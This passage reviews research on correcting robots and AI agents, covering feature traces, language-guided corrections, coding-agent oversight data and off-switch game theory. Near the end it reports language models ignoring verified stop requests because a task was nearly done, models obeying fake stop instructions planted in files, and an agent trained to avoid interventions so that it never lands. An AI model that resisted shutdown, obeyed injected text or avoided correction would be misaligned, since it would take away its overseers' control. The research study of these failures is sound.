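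The person instead gives feature traces. To teach the robot about the laptop, they place its hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guide it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

A small neural network then learns to turn the positions of the robot's joints and the objects into a number between 0 and 1. The training assumes that this number falls along each trace, so any two moments in a trace can be used as a comparison under the Bradley–Terry model, applied to one feature instead of the whole objective. The training also treats the starts of all traces as equal to one another, and likewise the ends. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 recorded moments, which gives 741 pairs per trace and more than 7,000 comparisons from ten traces. These comparisons are far from independent, but the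 person has to move the arm only ten times to provide them.

The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then goes back to the push it couldn't explain. The push moved the arm away from the laptop, which changed the new feature's value, so the ordinary rule can now give the feature a nonzero weight. The robot replans and goes around the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues first tested this on a real seven-jointed arm with traces from an expert. Ten traces were enough to learn most of six features fairly well, including distance from the table and from a person. A feature that penalised passing between two objects was the hardest to learn. In three tasks with one feature missing, the robot's objective was closer to the true one than an objective learned from the same number of full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations were longer and contained more data.

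Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features each, with ten traces per feature. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). Objectives built on these features were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, whereas someone at home would first have to work out what the robot was missing.

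A trace can also be ambiguous in the same way as a push. Ngui and colleagues put a cup next to the laptop and moved the arm away from both. All the models they tested learned from these traces to avoid the area where the two objects had stood, and none could learn that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one model learned roughly the right feature. That model received hand-built measurements of the robot's position relative to each object. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study.

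Their third test used a preference for avoiding the laptop only when the robot is carrying an open cup. The 2020 network learned the same feature for open and closed cups, because its input contained positions but nothing about lids. A robot can learn a new way of combining its measurements from traces, but it can't learn a feature that depends on something it doesn't measure.

Other work distinguishes problems that might look alike to the robot. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates a missing feature from one the robot has learned but that fails in a new setting, such as when a laptop is in an unfamiliar position. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that has the feature but can't tell whether the person cares about it. People whose demonstrations pass the laptop at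 widely varying distances may not mind the distance, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to control the distance.

Their robot compares this variation with what it would expect from someone attending to the feature. It then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. But the robot can ask only about features on a list it already has.

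### Using words to interpret a push

A person may prefer saying "laptop" to tracing the laptop's outline ten times. *QuickLAP*, which a group at MIT presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, lets people speak while they correct the robot. It uses their words to work out which existing features the correction was about and how far to move those features' weights, but it doesn't add new features.

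After each correction, the system queries a language model twice. The first answer marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to what the person said. The second gives a shift for each feature, meaning how much its weight should rise or fall, and a confidence m between 0 and 1. The robot treats the shift as a noisy measurement of the difference between its own weights and the person's. It combines this with the usual model of the push, and the most probable new weight has an exact formula:

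new weight = old weight + (V × change in feature + shift) / (V/A + 1)

Here V expresses doubt about the words. With the settings that *QuickLAP* uses for driving,

V = [1.2 × (1 − m) / (0.001 + m)]²

so V is zero at full confidence and becomes very large as confidence approaches zero. A says how freely the weight can move, and is 1 for a relevant feature and one millionth for an irrelevant one. When the words are certain, the weight changes by the shift. When they are worthless, V dominates and the change is A times the change in the feature, which is the rule for pushes alone.

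Take the earlier push that lowered the height feature by 0.30 and accidentally raised the tilt feature by 0.15, with both weights starting at zero. The person says "lower". Suppose the language model marks only height as relevant and suggests a shift of −1 with a confidence of 0.8. Then V is 0.09, and the new height weight is

(0.09 × (−0.30) − 1) / (0.09 + 1) = −0.94

The tilt weight stays at zero because A is tiny. If the person had shouted "careful!" instead, the language model might have marked both features as relevant, with a confidence of only 0.2. With the same suggested shift for height and none for tilt, the results are:

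| Feedback | Height weight | Tilt weight |
|---|---|---|
| Push alone | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Push and "lower" | −0.94 | 0.00 |
| Push and "careful!" | −0.33 | +0.14 |

A clear remark removes the accidental lesson about tilt, and a vague one leaves most of it in place.

To keep the learning stable, the system also limits each shift in a feature's weight to five times the amount by which the push changed that feature. Words therefore can't change the weight of a feature that the push didn't change. If someone says "and keep away from the vase" while pressing the mug straight down, the robot learns nothing about the vase if the mug's distance from it hasn't changed.

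### From simulated speakers to real ones

The first tests used simulated people. A simulated arm had to carry a block past an obstacle, and pulling it away from the obstacle also took it further from its goal. The simulated person made one of six remarks with each correction, ranging from "Avoid the obstacle" to "AHH!". The researchers compared the full method with a version that learned from the physical correction alone and one that left the correction out of the formula. The table shows the error in what the robot learned, along with results from a later study in which real people drove a simulated car. The two rows come from different tasks, so errors are comparable only within a row.

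| Test | Physical input only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, simulated person | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Simulated car, 15 non-expert drivers | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

In the first row, including the push in the formula made no difference, but the prompt for the language-only version already told the language model how much the push had changed each feature. When the researchers withheld this information, the model couldn't interpret remarks such as "Stay away!", and errors were much higher. The first row therefore shows that a language model can replace the formula when it has the same evidence, not that the robot could do without the push.

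The researchers also tried using the words only to select the relevant features, while the push set the size of each change. This barely helped on the arm, where the error was 0.100. Most of the benefit came from the shifts that the language model proposed, and so depended on the model's estimate of how much an obstacle should matter.

In simulated driving, the full method again did best or close to it. Compared with physical input alone, it reduced the error by 70 and 87 percent on the two simplest roads, and by 23 and 35 percent on the two roads with other cars. The reduction of over 70 percent that *QuickLAP* claims therefore holds only for the two simplest roads. The error was lower when remarks were more specific, averaging 0.28 across the roads after "Be careful" and 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone".

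Twelve expert users then corrected a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse while speaking into a microphone. Both versions with language did better than physical input alone and about as well as each other, as in the simulations.

The 15 non-experts used a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers showed them the driving they should teach, and each person used all three versions. This time the language-only version did hardly better than the wheel alone, and the combination had a significantly lower error than either. People also ranked the combination first and found it easier to understand and more collaborative than the version without language. They didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

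The researchers attribute the change to the way real people talk. The simulated remarks were all about avoiding something, and the robot had a feature for distance from that thing. Real drivers said things like "move to the right lane". The car had a feature for staying in the centre of a lane, but none for being in the right-hand one. A driver might have wanted that lane because of a cone, a puddle or another car, and it is impossible to tell which from the words alone. If the language model's reported confidence is low, the formula relies on the movement of the wheel instead. The experts' results are consistent with this explanation, since their remarks may have fitted the robot's features better, but the researchers did not measure how much of the difference came from phrasing.

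Some people also contradicted themselves. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. Suppose the steering lowered the feature for distance from the obstacle by 0.20, and the language model suggested a shift of +0.8. From the steering alone, the car would learn to prefer being close, with a change of −0.20. With a confidence of 0.8, the formula gives +0.72, so the car learns to prefer keeping its distance. With a confidence of 0.2, it gives −0.16, so the car still learns to prefer being close. The result changes sign at a confidence of about 0.37.

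In this case the words were right, and the combined method avoided learning the wrong lesson. But a person might instead say "left" while correctly steering right. The formula can't distinguish the two cases, so the result depends on the confidence that the language model reports. *QuickLAP* assumes that this number is reasonably accurate and doesn't test what happens when it isn't. The paper also describes a few incidents but doesn't systematically analyze contradictory feedback. In one incident, someone said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model worked out what they meant because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

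These people used a SpaceMouse or a steering wheel instead of pushing on a robot arm, so they didn't feel the arm resist or cause the accidental tilts that come from pressing on a chain of joints. With real pushes, words might be more useful because the pushes are more ambiguous, or less useful because people may talk less clearly while straining against a machine. Delay could also matter, since recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds, and each run in the original study of pushes lasted only 15 seconds. The researchers expect faster models to bring the delay below one second.

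### When the language model has no suitable feature either

Suppose the person pushes the arm sideways and says "not over the laptop", but the robot still has features only for height and tilt. *QuickLAP* gives its language model a fixed list of features and asks it to judge each one. The model's best option is to mark both as irrelevant, which leaves the weights almost unchanged. If it instead picks height as the closest match, the result could be worse than with no words at all. The push changed the height feature by 0.10, so the limit allows a shift of up to 0.5, five times the shift from the push alone. *QuickLAP* has no equivalent of t, the probability that any feature fits.

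The language model in this example can interpret the word "laptop", but it cannot add "distance from the laptop" to the list of features. Newer systems try to make this possible. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use language models to detect when the existing features can't account for a set of demonstrations and to define new ones without human help. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from what people say. Its language models can add a feature, broaden one that is too specific, or hide one that is irrelevant, because a system that can only add features ends up with many narrow ones. Both methods then learn the feature weights from demonstrations instead of pushes.

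A definition is useful only if the robot can measure what it refers to. If the robot can locate laptops, it can calculate its distance from one. But it can't apply a rule about open cups without seeing whether a cup has a lid, even if the language model produces a well-worded rule.

The problem is harder still when the language model lacks the concept or the person can't put it into words. Someone may push the arm away because the way it moves makes them nervous. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature too abstract for people to know how to teach. If the discomfort depends only on where the arm is, the person could still teach it by guiding the arm from an uncomfortable position to a comfortable one. But guiding the arm through positions won't capture discomfort that depends on how suddenly the arm starts moving, or on whether a child is asleep in the next room. The robot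 can then stop and ask, or ignore the push, but it has no established way to learn the reason.

Giving the robot a much longer list of features would make such gaps rarer, but also harder to detect. When the robot considered only height and tilt, the sideways push looked like wasted effort. If it also has a feature for distance from the edge of the table, and the laptop is near the edge, the same push looks like an efficient way to move the arm away from the edge. The robot therefore estimates a high β and confidently learns the wrong rule. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem with rich sets of objectives, which only more varied feedback can solve. In this example, the mistake would become apparent when someone moved the laptop to the middle of the table and had to push the arm away from it again.

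## Do people correct software agents as they correct robot arms?

A robot that measures only height and tilt can't use the words "not over the laptop". Software agents rarely have this problem. They are language models that act through tools, by editing files, running commands, clicking through web pages or drafting documents, and they can often follow an instruction whose reason nobody listed in advance. They have no arm to push, but people object to their work in ways that roughly match the four channels:

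| Channel with an arm | Counterpart with software | What carries over | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Editing the agent's draft or code | The person changes the agent's own work, so both versions are on record | The agent has usually stopped, so the person can't feel what it was about to do |
| Takeover | Using the browser or keyboard in the agent's place | The record shows when the person stepped in and what they did | Stepping in is often not a complaint |
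| Comparison | Choosing between two answers | Both options are known, and choosing takes no skill at producing either | Two long programs take far longer to compare than two clips of a mug |
| Words | Sending a chat message | The message can name a reason, a condition or an absent object | No push accompanies it to show how much "shorter" means |

The update rule for pushes also relies on physics. Moving a springy arm twice as far takes twice the force, so the size of a push is some evidence of how much the person cares. In a text editor, the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much the person minded, because one search-and-replace command can change forty files, while a single wrong number may take an hour to find.

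A person can also see an arm moving toward a mistake and stop it on the way. At 20 centimetres per second, the arm needs five seconds to reach a laptop a metre away. An email gives no such warning. Most actions by software agents are easier to undo than spilled coffee, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates from nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions agents take, that only 0.8 percent are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would take about four that nobody can undo.

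### What an edit reveals

People who use a writing assistant often edit its drafts anyway, so they provide this evidence without extra work. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao and colleagues (2024) proposed inferring the preference behind a person's edits and using it to write the next draft. Their method did better than the alternatives on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, and they left tests with people to future work. An edit is also as ambiguous as a push, because someone who cuts a paragraph may dislike its length, its tone or one false claim in it.

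An edited draft is presumably better than the original, so the two form a comparison, and the edited draft is also an example to copy. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses edits from deployment logs as preferences, examples and a source of reward, and finds that combining types of feedback trains better policies. The paper also considers the possibility that the agent will later serve people whose preferences differ from those of the people who made the edits.

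These methods work best when people replace what they dislike, but developers mostly delete it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who used coding agents, and traced the agents' code line by line where possible. In sessions where agents contributed to the saved code, 59.4 percent of what they wrote survived. People deleted 29.8 percent and overwrote only about 3 percent with their own code, and the agents rewrote the rest themselves. The researchers checked 100 deletions and found that 92 of the deleted passages had not reappeared in any form. A deletion doesn't show the agent what to write instead, just as shoving a robot arm away doesn't show it where to go.

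### Mostly words, and mostly afterwards

Baumann and colleagues also counted objections in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and objected in words after about 46 percent. The median turn lasts about 20 seconds, so users usually lose little time by waiting for it to end. This looks more like the remarks people typed about a spoon and a pan after watching the whole motion than like pushing an arm.

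The sample leaves out some of the worst sessions, because a developer who abandons all of an agent's work never saves the log. The developers also chose to publish their sessions, and a language model labelled their objections.

Follow-up messages can be training data too, if the method can ignore those that aren't corrections. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from what users write after an answer. When the next message was unrelated to the answer, the training signal was close to zero.

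Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined an earlier release of the same data with other public logs. In 20,574 sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Only 1,504 ended in a visible fix. The agent made 91 percent of those fixes after the developer objected, and developers reported taking over in 5.5 percent. But the researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected in the chat, so they missed repairs that developers made without saying anything. Takeovers are probably more common than the 5.5 percent figure suggests.

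When the agent had done more than the developer asked, takeovers rose to 13 percent of visible fixes. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to undo. If so, people choose how to correct an agent based on the effort required, as Jeon and colleagues proposed for robots.

### What an approval is worth

Coding agents can also ask permission before they act, which gives people a chance to object. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and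 more interruptions don't necessarily mean that people catch a larger share of the agent's mistakes.

Approving each step by hand may not catch many mistakes either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. These testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with an automated check. Still, the drop is what we would expect if people stop reading the requests.

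Suppose people approve ordinary requests with probability 0.97 and dangerous ones with probability 0.86. An approval is then weak evidence that a request is safe (a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to 1), while a refusal is stronger evidence that it is dangerous (about 4.7 to 1). These ratios are rough because the figures come from different groups of people. Spencer and colleagues' method treats being left alone as endorsement, and an agent that treated every approval the same way would learn from many endorsements that people did not mean to give.

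### Do people wait for progress to stall?

People supervising a robot arm tended to take over when its progress stalled rather than at its first poor action. Some evidence suggests that stalls prompt people to interrupt software agents too. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32 percent, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

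*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people can edit an agent's plan, take over its browser and hand it back, and approve risky actions. In an hour-long study, 12 people used it to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and pricing aquarium passes. Eight took over or intervened because the agent was slow, and seven because they thought it had made a mistake.

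Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with an agent. People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing and when it got stuck in a loop, but the researchers don't report how often each happened. They also stepped in when the agent's choices made them notice a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as for a brand of toothpaste.

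None of these studies settles the question. A slow agent may be making steady progress, and a person who corrects it may be reacting to the first mistake or the fifth. Teegavarapu and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they estimated at every step how far the robot was from finishing. These studies include no such estimate for a software agent.

People also take over for reasons unrelated to either explanation. In Anthropic's data, 19 percent of interruptions came from people who already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of Mozannar and colleagues' participants took over to look around a website or keep control of sensitive information. RLIF penalises the step before every takeover, so it would teach an agent to avoid steps that lead to these takeovers, such as opening a payment page.

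People also differ in how often they intervene. Huq and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups, one of which hardly ever intervened. In that group, a lack of intervention is almost no evidence of whether the agent did well. Interventions by the other participants were hard to predict. The best trained model was right on 85.3 percent of test steps, exactly as often as a rule that always predicts no intervention, although the model did identify some interventions, which the rule never does.

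### What people can see of the plan

A software agent has no arm for a person to feel, so they have to read its plan, if it shows one. When people can see the plan, they often object. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7 percent of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to submit its plan so that it could start work, though such submissions made up only 0.1 percent of all actions. These people objected before the agent had carried anything out, without waiting for it to stall or make a mistake. Plans are also more open to revision than routine commands, which may explain part of the difference in rejection rates.

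In *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agent proposes one action at a time on a web page, and the person can pause the agent, reject the proposal or do something else. As in PHIL's preview, the rejected action stays on record next to the person's own. In case studies on five websites, people and the agent together succeeded 95 percent of the time, with people taking 15.2 percent of the steps.

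Longer records are harder to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. The first appears to use the same sessions as the *Magentic-UI* study. Of 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result even though a person was supervising. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two. A software agent's log is its own account of what it did, whereas someone holding a robot arm feels the motion directly.

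The third study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people who used the old display.

Programmers have similar trouble with finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

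A visible failure made programmers more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few tasks, the size of this drop is uncertain. Programmers spent 62 percent of their time not typing when they caught a defect, compared with 43 percent when they missed one. An agent that tracks only typing could therefore mistake careful review for absence.

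### One person and many agents

In the robot studies, each supervisor watched one robot. With software agents, several of Mozannar and colleagues' participants wanted to run tasks in the background, and one said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". The researchers say the main limit on running many agents at once is people's ability to oversee and manage them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone supervises ten agents and looks at each for one minute in every ten. If a mistake stays reversible for two minutes, they will look at the right agent in time in 30 percent of cases. With 20 agents, each getting one minute in 20, the figure falls to 15 percent. The supervisor also has to recognise the mistake. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers with one agent each and several minutes per task fixed 39 percent of silent defects. At that rate, the supervisor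 of ten agents would catch about 12 percent of mistakes in time to undo them. But they would have time to get to a mistake in a draft that nobody will send until tomorrow.

Long tasks are hard to supervise even with one agent. In Baumann and colleagues' data, one turn in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones, and it considers both figures upper bounds. By the time someone returns to a long task, the agent may have built hours of work on an early mistake. Four of Mozannar and colleagues' participants asked for a way to change a completed step and run the task again from there.

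A late correction is also weak training data. With RLIF's discount, a mistake 500 steps before the penalised step would get a penalty of only −0.007, and every step between the two would get a larger one.

Some people set fixed limits on a software agent instead of watching it. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), one interviewee described capping how long an agent may run and how much text it may process. Another wanted a clearly defined signal for when a person should step in. Time and text limits stop a runaway agent but give little information about what it did wrong.

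Agents with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 percent and the other 29.6 percent.

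## Which form of correction suits which agent and which mistake?

How much supervision an agent needs depends partly on how people can correct it. Nobody can push back an email that has gone out, and a typed remark may arrive after an arm has knocked the mug over. Four questions narrow the choice of interface:

1. Can the person see the mistake in time?
2. Can they perform the fix?
3. Can they say the reason?
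4. Can anyone undo the action?

The first and fourth questions should be considered together. If someone can undo the action, noticing a mistake late only wastes time, and they can correct the finished work. If nobody can undo it and the person would notice too late, the agent has to show its plan and wait for an answer. How early people notice also depends on the agent. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that earlier methods assume people can tell accurately when a correction is necessary, and don't account for how the robot's behaviour affects people's decision to step in.

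Some forms of correction require skill. A person who can make a small fix can push the robot's arm or edit the agent's draft, and one who can make a large fix can take over. Someone who can do neither can still stop the agent, compare two results or describe the problem. If the person can explain the reason for the correction, the explanation is worth adding to any of these. If they can't, a push or a comparison still gives the agent some evidence.

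### Three cases

| | Arm near a person | Coding agent on a long task | Agent spending money |
|---|---|---|---|
| See it in time? | Usually, if the arm moves slowly | Rarely, once work has started | Only if the agent asks first |
| Perform the fix? | Small fixes, by hand | Often, but slowly | Yes, by choosing something else |
| Say the reason? | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |
| Undo it? | Not a spill or an injury | Mostly, if earlier versions exist | Often not |
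| Suggested interface | Pushes with words, and a stop within reach | Plan review, checkpoints, messages and edits | Spending cap, and approval of large payments |

Experiments with real arms support using pushes for small fixes. Combining words with pushes is an inference, because people in the speech experiments used a SpaceMouse or a steering wheel instead of pushing a robot. The stop button covers faults that the person can't correct by hand, but not those that happen too quickly for the person to press it. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second reaches a face 10 centimetres away in half a second, so the controller has to handle that case by limiting speed and yielding on contact.

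Evidence from software favours objecting early when correcting a coding agent. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, and programmers miss most hidden defects in finished code. The idea that checkpoints during a long task would catch more mistakes is an inference, which the robot studies support only indirectly, by showing that late takeovers are worse training data.

People already guard against actions they can't undo. Huq and colleagues found that users of web agents sometimes stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially in tasks they had already had to repeat because of its errors. An agent that spends money could spare them this by asking before each payment, but frequent requests wear out people's attention. Asking is worthwhile when

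chance the payment is wrong × chance the person notices × loss > cost of the interruption

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one payment in a hundred is wrong, a wrong payment loses $400, and an interruption takes a dollar's worth of the person's attention. Asking is then worthwhile only if the person would notice at least a quarter of the wrong payments. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, each request would save 54 cents on average, less than the dollar of attention it takes. For payments of $4,000, it would save $5.44. This favours asking rarely, about large sums, and capping the rest, since a cap limits losses even when nobody is looking.

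*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the allocation of limited oversight as a separate problem from working out what people want. Limited oversight was a problem before language-model agents. *Trial without Error* (2017) tested a scheme in which people intervened while a program learned Atari games, and reported serious problems in scaling the scheme up.

### What a stop tells the agent

A stop prevents harm whether or not the agent learns anything from it. It can also be evidence. Jeon and colleagues give it a choice set of two options, switching the robot off and doing nothing. Switching off stands for the path so far, followed by staying still for the rest of the task. Doing nothing stands for the whole planned path. The noisy-rational model then gives

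P(stop) = σ(β × (score of halted path − score of planned path))

Suppose the robot is carrying the mug over a laptop. Delivery is worth 5 points, a halted robot scores zero, and the robot doesn't know whether passing over the laptop subtracts 0 or 8 points for the person. At β = 1, the person stops the robot with probability 0.007 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, so a stop multiplies the odds of the second case by about 142.

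But the robot gets that answer only because it considered no other explanation. Suppose the person doesn't mind the laptop but no longer wants coffee, so delivery is worth −3 to them. They would also stop the robot with probability 0.95. A stop shows that the plan is worse than doing nothing, but not which part of it is bad or what to do instead. The person needs another form of correction to teach the robot that, and they can use it once the arm has stopped.

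### Why an agent might allow a stop

An agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent a stop, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that uncertainty about the goal can give it a reason to allow one. In their game, a robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but it doesn't know the action's value to them, U. Its incentive to wait is

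E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs and p(U) is the probability that the person lets an action of value U go ahead. A person who never errs blocks exactly the actions with negative value, so waiting is never worse than acting.

Suppose a good action is worth 10 points and a bad one −20. The table shows the average score for each choice, depending on how sure the robot is that the action is good.

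| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

At 80 percent confidence, the robot should wait even for a fallible person. At 98 percent, it does better to bypass a person who errs just one time in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result in some cases. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also warn against simply making the robot less sure of everything, because it would then be of little use.

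The argument therefore depends on the robot being unsure when it ought to be. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns the objective from the person's orders and then decides whether to follow them. It does better than a robot that always obeys if its model is right and the person makes mistakes. But if its model lacks a feature that matters to the person, it obeys less than it should and can do worse. For example, the robot that measures only height and tilt never follows an order to go the long way round the laptop, however often the person repeats it, because that isn't the best action under any objective it can represent.

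In simulations, giving the robot extra, irrelevant features made it more obedient. Bobu's group found that a long list of features can also hide the fact that a needed one is missing. Both happen because, with more features, more orders and pushes look reasonable under some objective. A long list therefore makes the robot safer to stop, since it is more likely to obey an order, but riskier to teach, since it is more likely to learn the wrong lesson from a push.

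Milli and colleagues also propose an initial period of obedience. For example, the robot follows the first ten orders and checks whether the objective it would infer from each order alone would have led it to take the same action. If it often would not have, the robot probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

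Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a stop should work even when the agent's code is wrong. In his example, an agent has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases the faulty agent ignores the order to stop and loses 50 points, an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases, which is more than the game can ever yield. If the agent is instead hard-coded to obey the stop, the person can earn 0.9 points on average. But the loss returns if the faulty agent can avoid the situations in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes the agent shut down even when nothing is wrong, and a reward exactly equal to what it would have earned by continuing fails as soon as there is some small gain from avoiding the button. Carey concludes that a stop should depend on one small, verified piece of code instead of on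 everything the agent believes.

Even a correct agent may have a reason not to wait if it knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an agent has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

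| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person does best by allowing the code on 2.0 and blocking it on 1.0, which averages 1 point. If the agent runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average is 1.75. The agent therefore does better by sometimes bypassing the person, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its interests. If the agent could tell the person which code it has, waiting would average 2 points and again be the better choice. However, Garber and colleagues prove that partial communication can make the best agent defer less. This is a reason for an agent asking to make a payment to show the person everything relevant to the decision, including the price and the seller.

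*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent that learns preferences will shut down when it should, but only under several conditions. For example, the agent must know what the person has observed, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most agents in practice will have settled goals rather than uncertain ones, but acknowledges rival views, such as Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference could make deference stable.

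### What agents do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and tested whether seven language models complied. Each model received six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, which gave 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a signature to see whether the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent on real developers' sessions. The open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, at 11.7 percent.

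Some models checked the signature, found it valid and still didn't stop. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures followed a successful check. In some responses, the models put the task first or argued that the task was nearly done. When a budget warning also told Kimi K3 to stop, the model wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The reasons models gave may not be the real causes. The tests also measured only how models responded to a message, not whether an agent would prevent one from arriving.

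Without the signature, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 on the second benchmark rose from zero to 23 percent. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored real requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. An agent that can't verify who is asking can ignore its operator or obey text that a stranger put in a file. An operator can avoid both problems by ending the process from outside, as with Carey's small, verified piece of code.

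Developers' published rules treat instructions and stops differently. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. This makes an instruction strong evidence about the objective, much as in the models of language for robots, and the agent has to use judgement where no instruction applies. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026 in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model therefore would not be allowed to carry on because its work was nearly finished, but Microsoft had not yet used the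 draft in training.

### Avoiding corrections instead of mistakes

Training can also give an agent a reason to avoid being corrected. RLIF penalises the step before each takeover, so a robot can raise its score by making fewer mistakes or simply by avoiding takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated spacecraft that is supposed to land. The supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A craft trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it was never stopped but also never landed.

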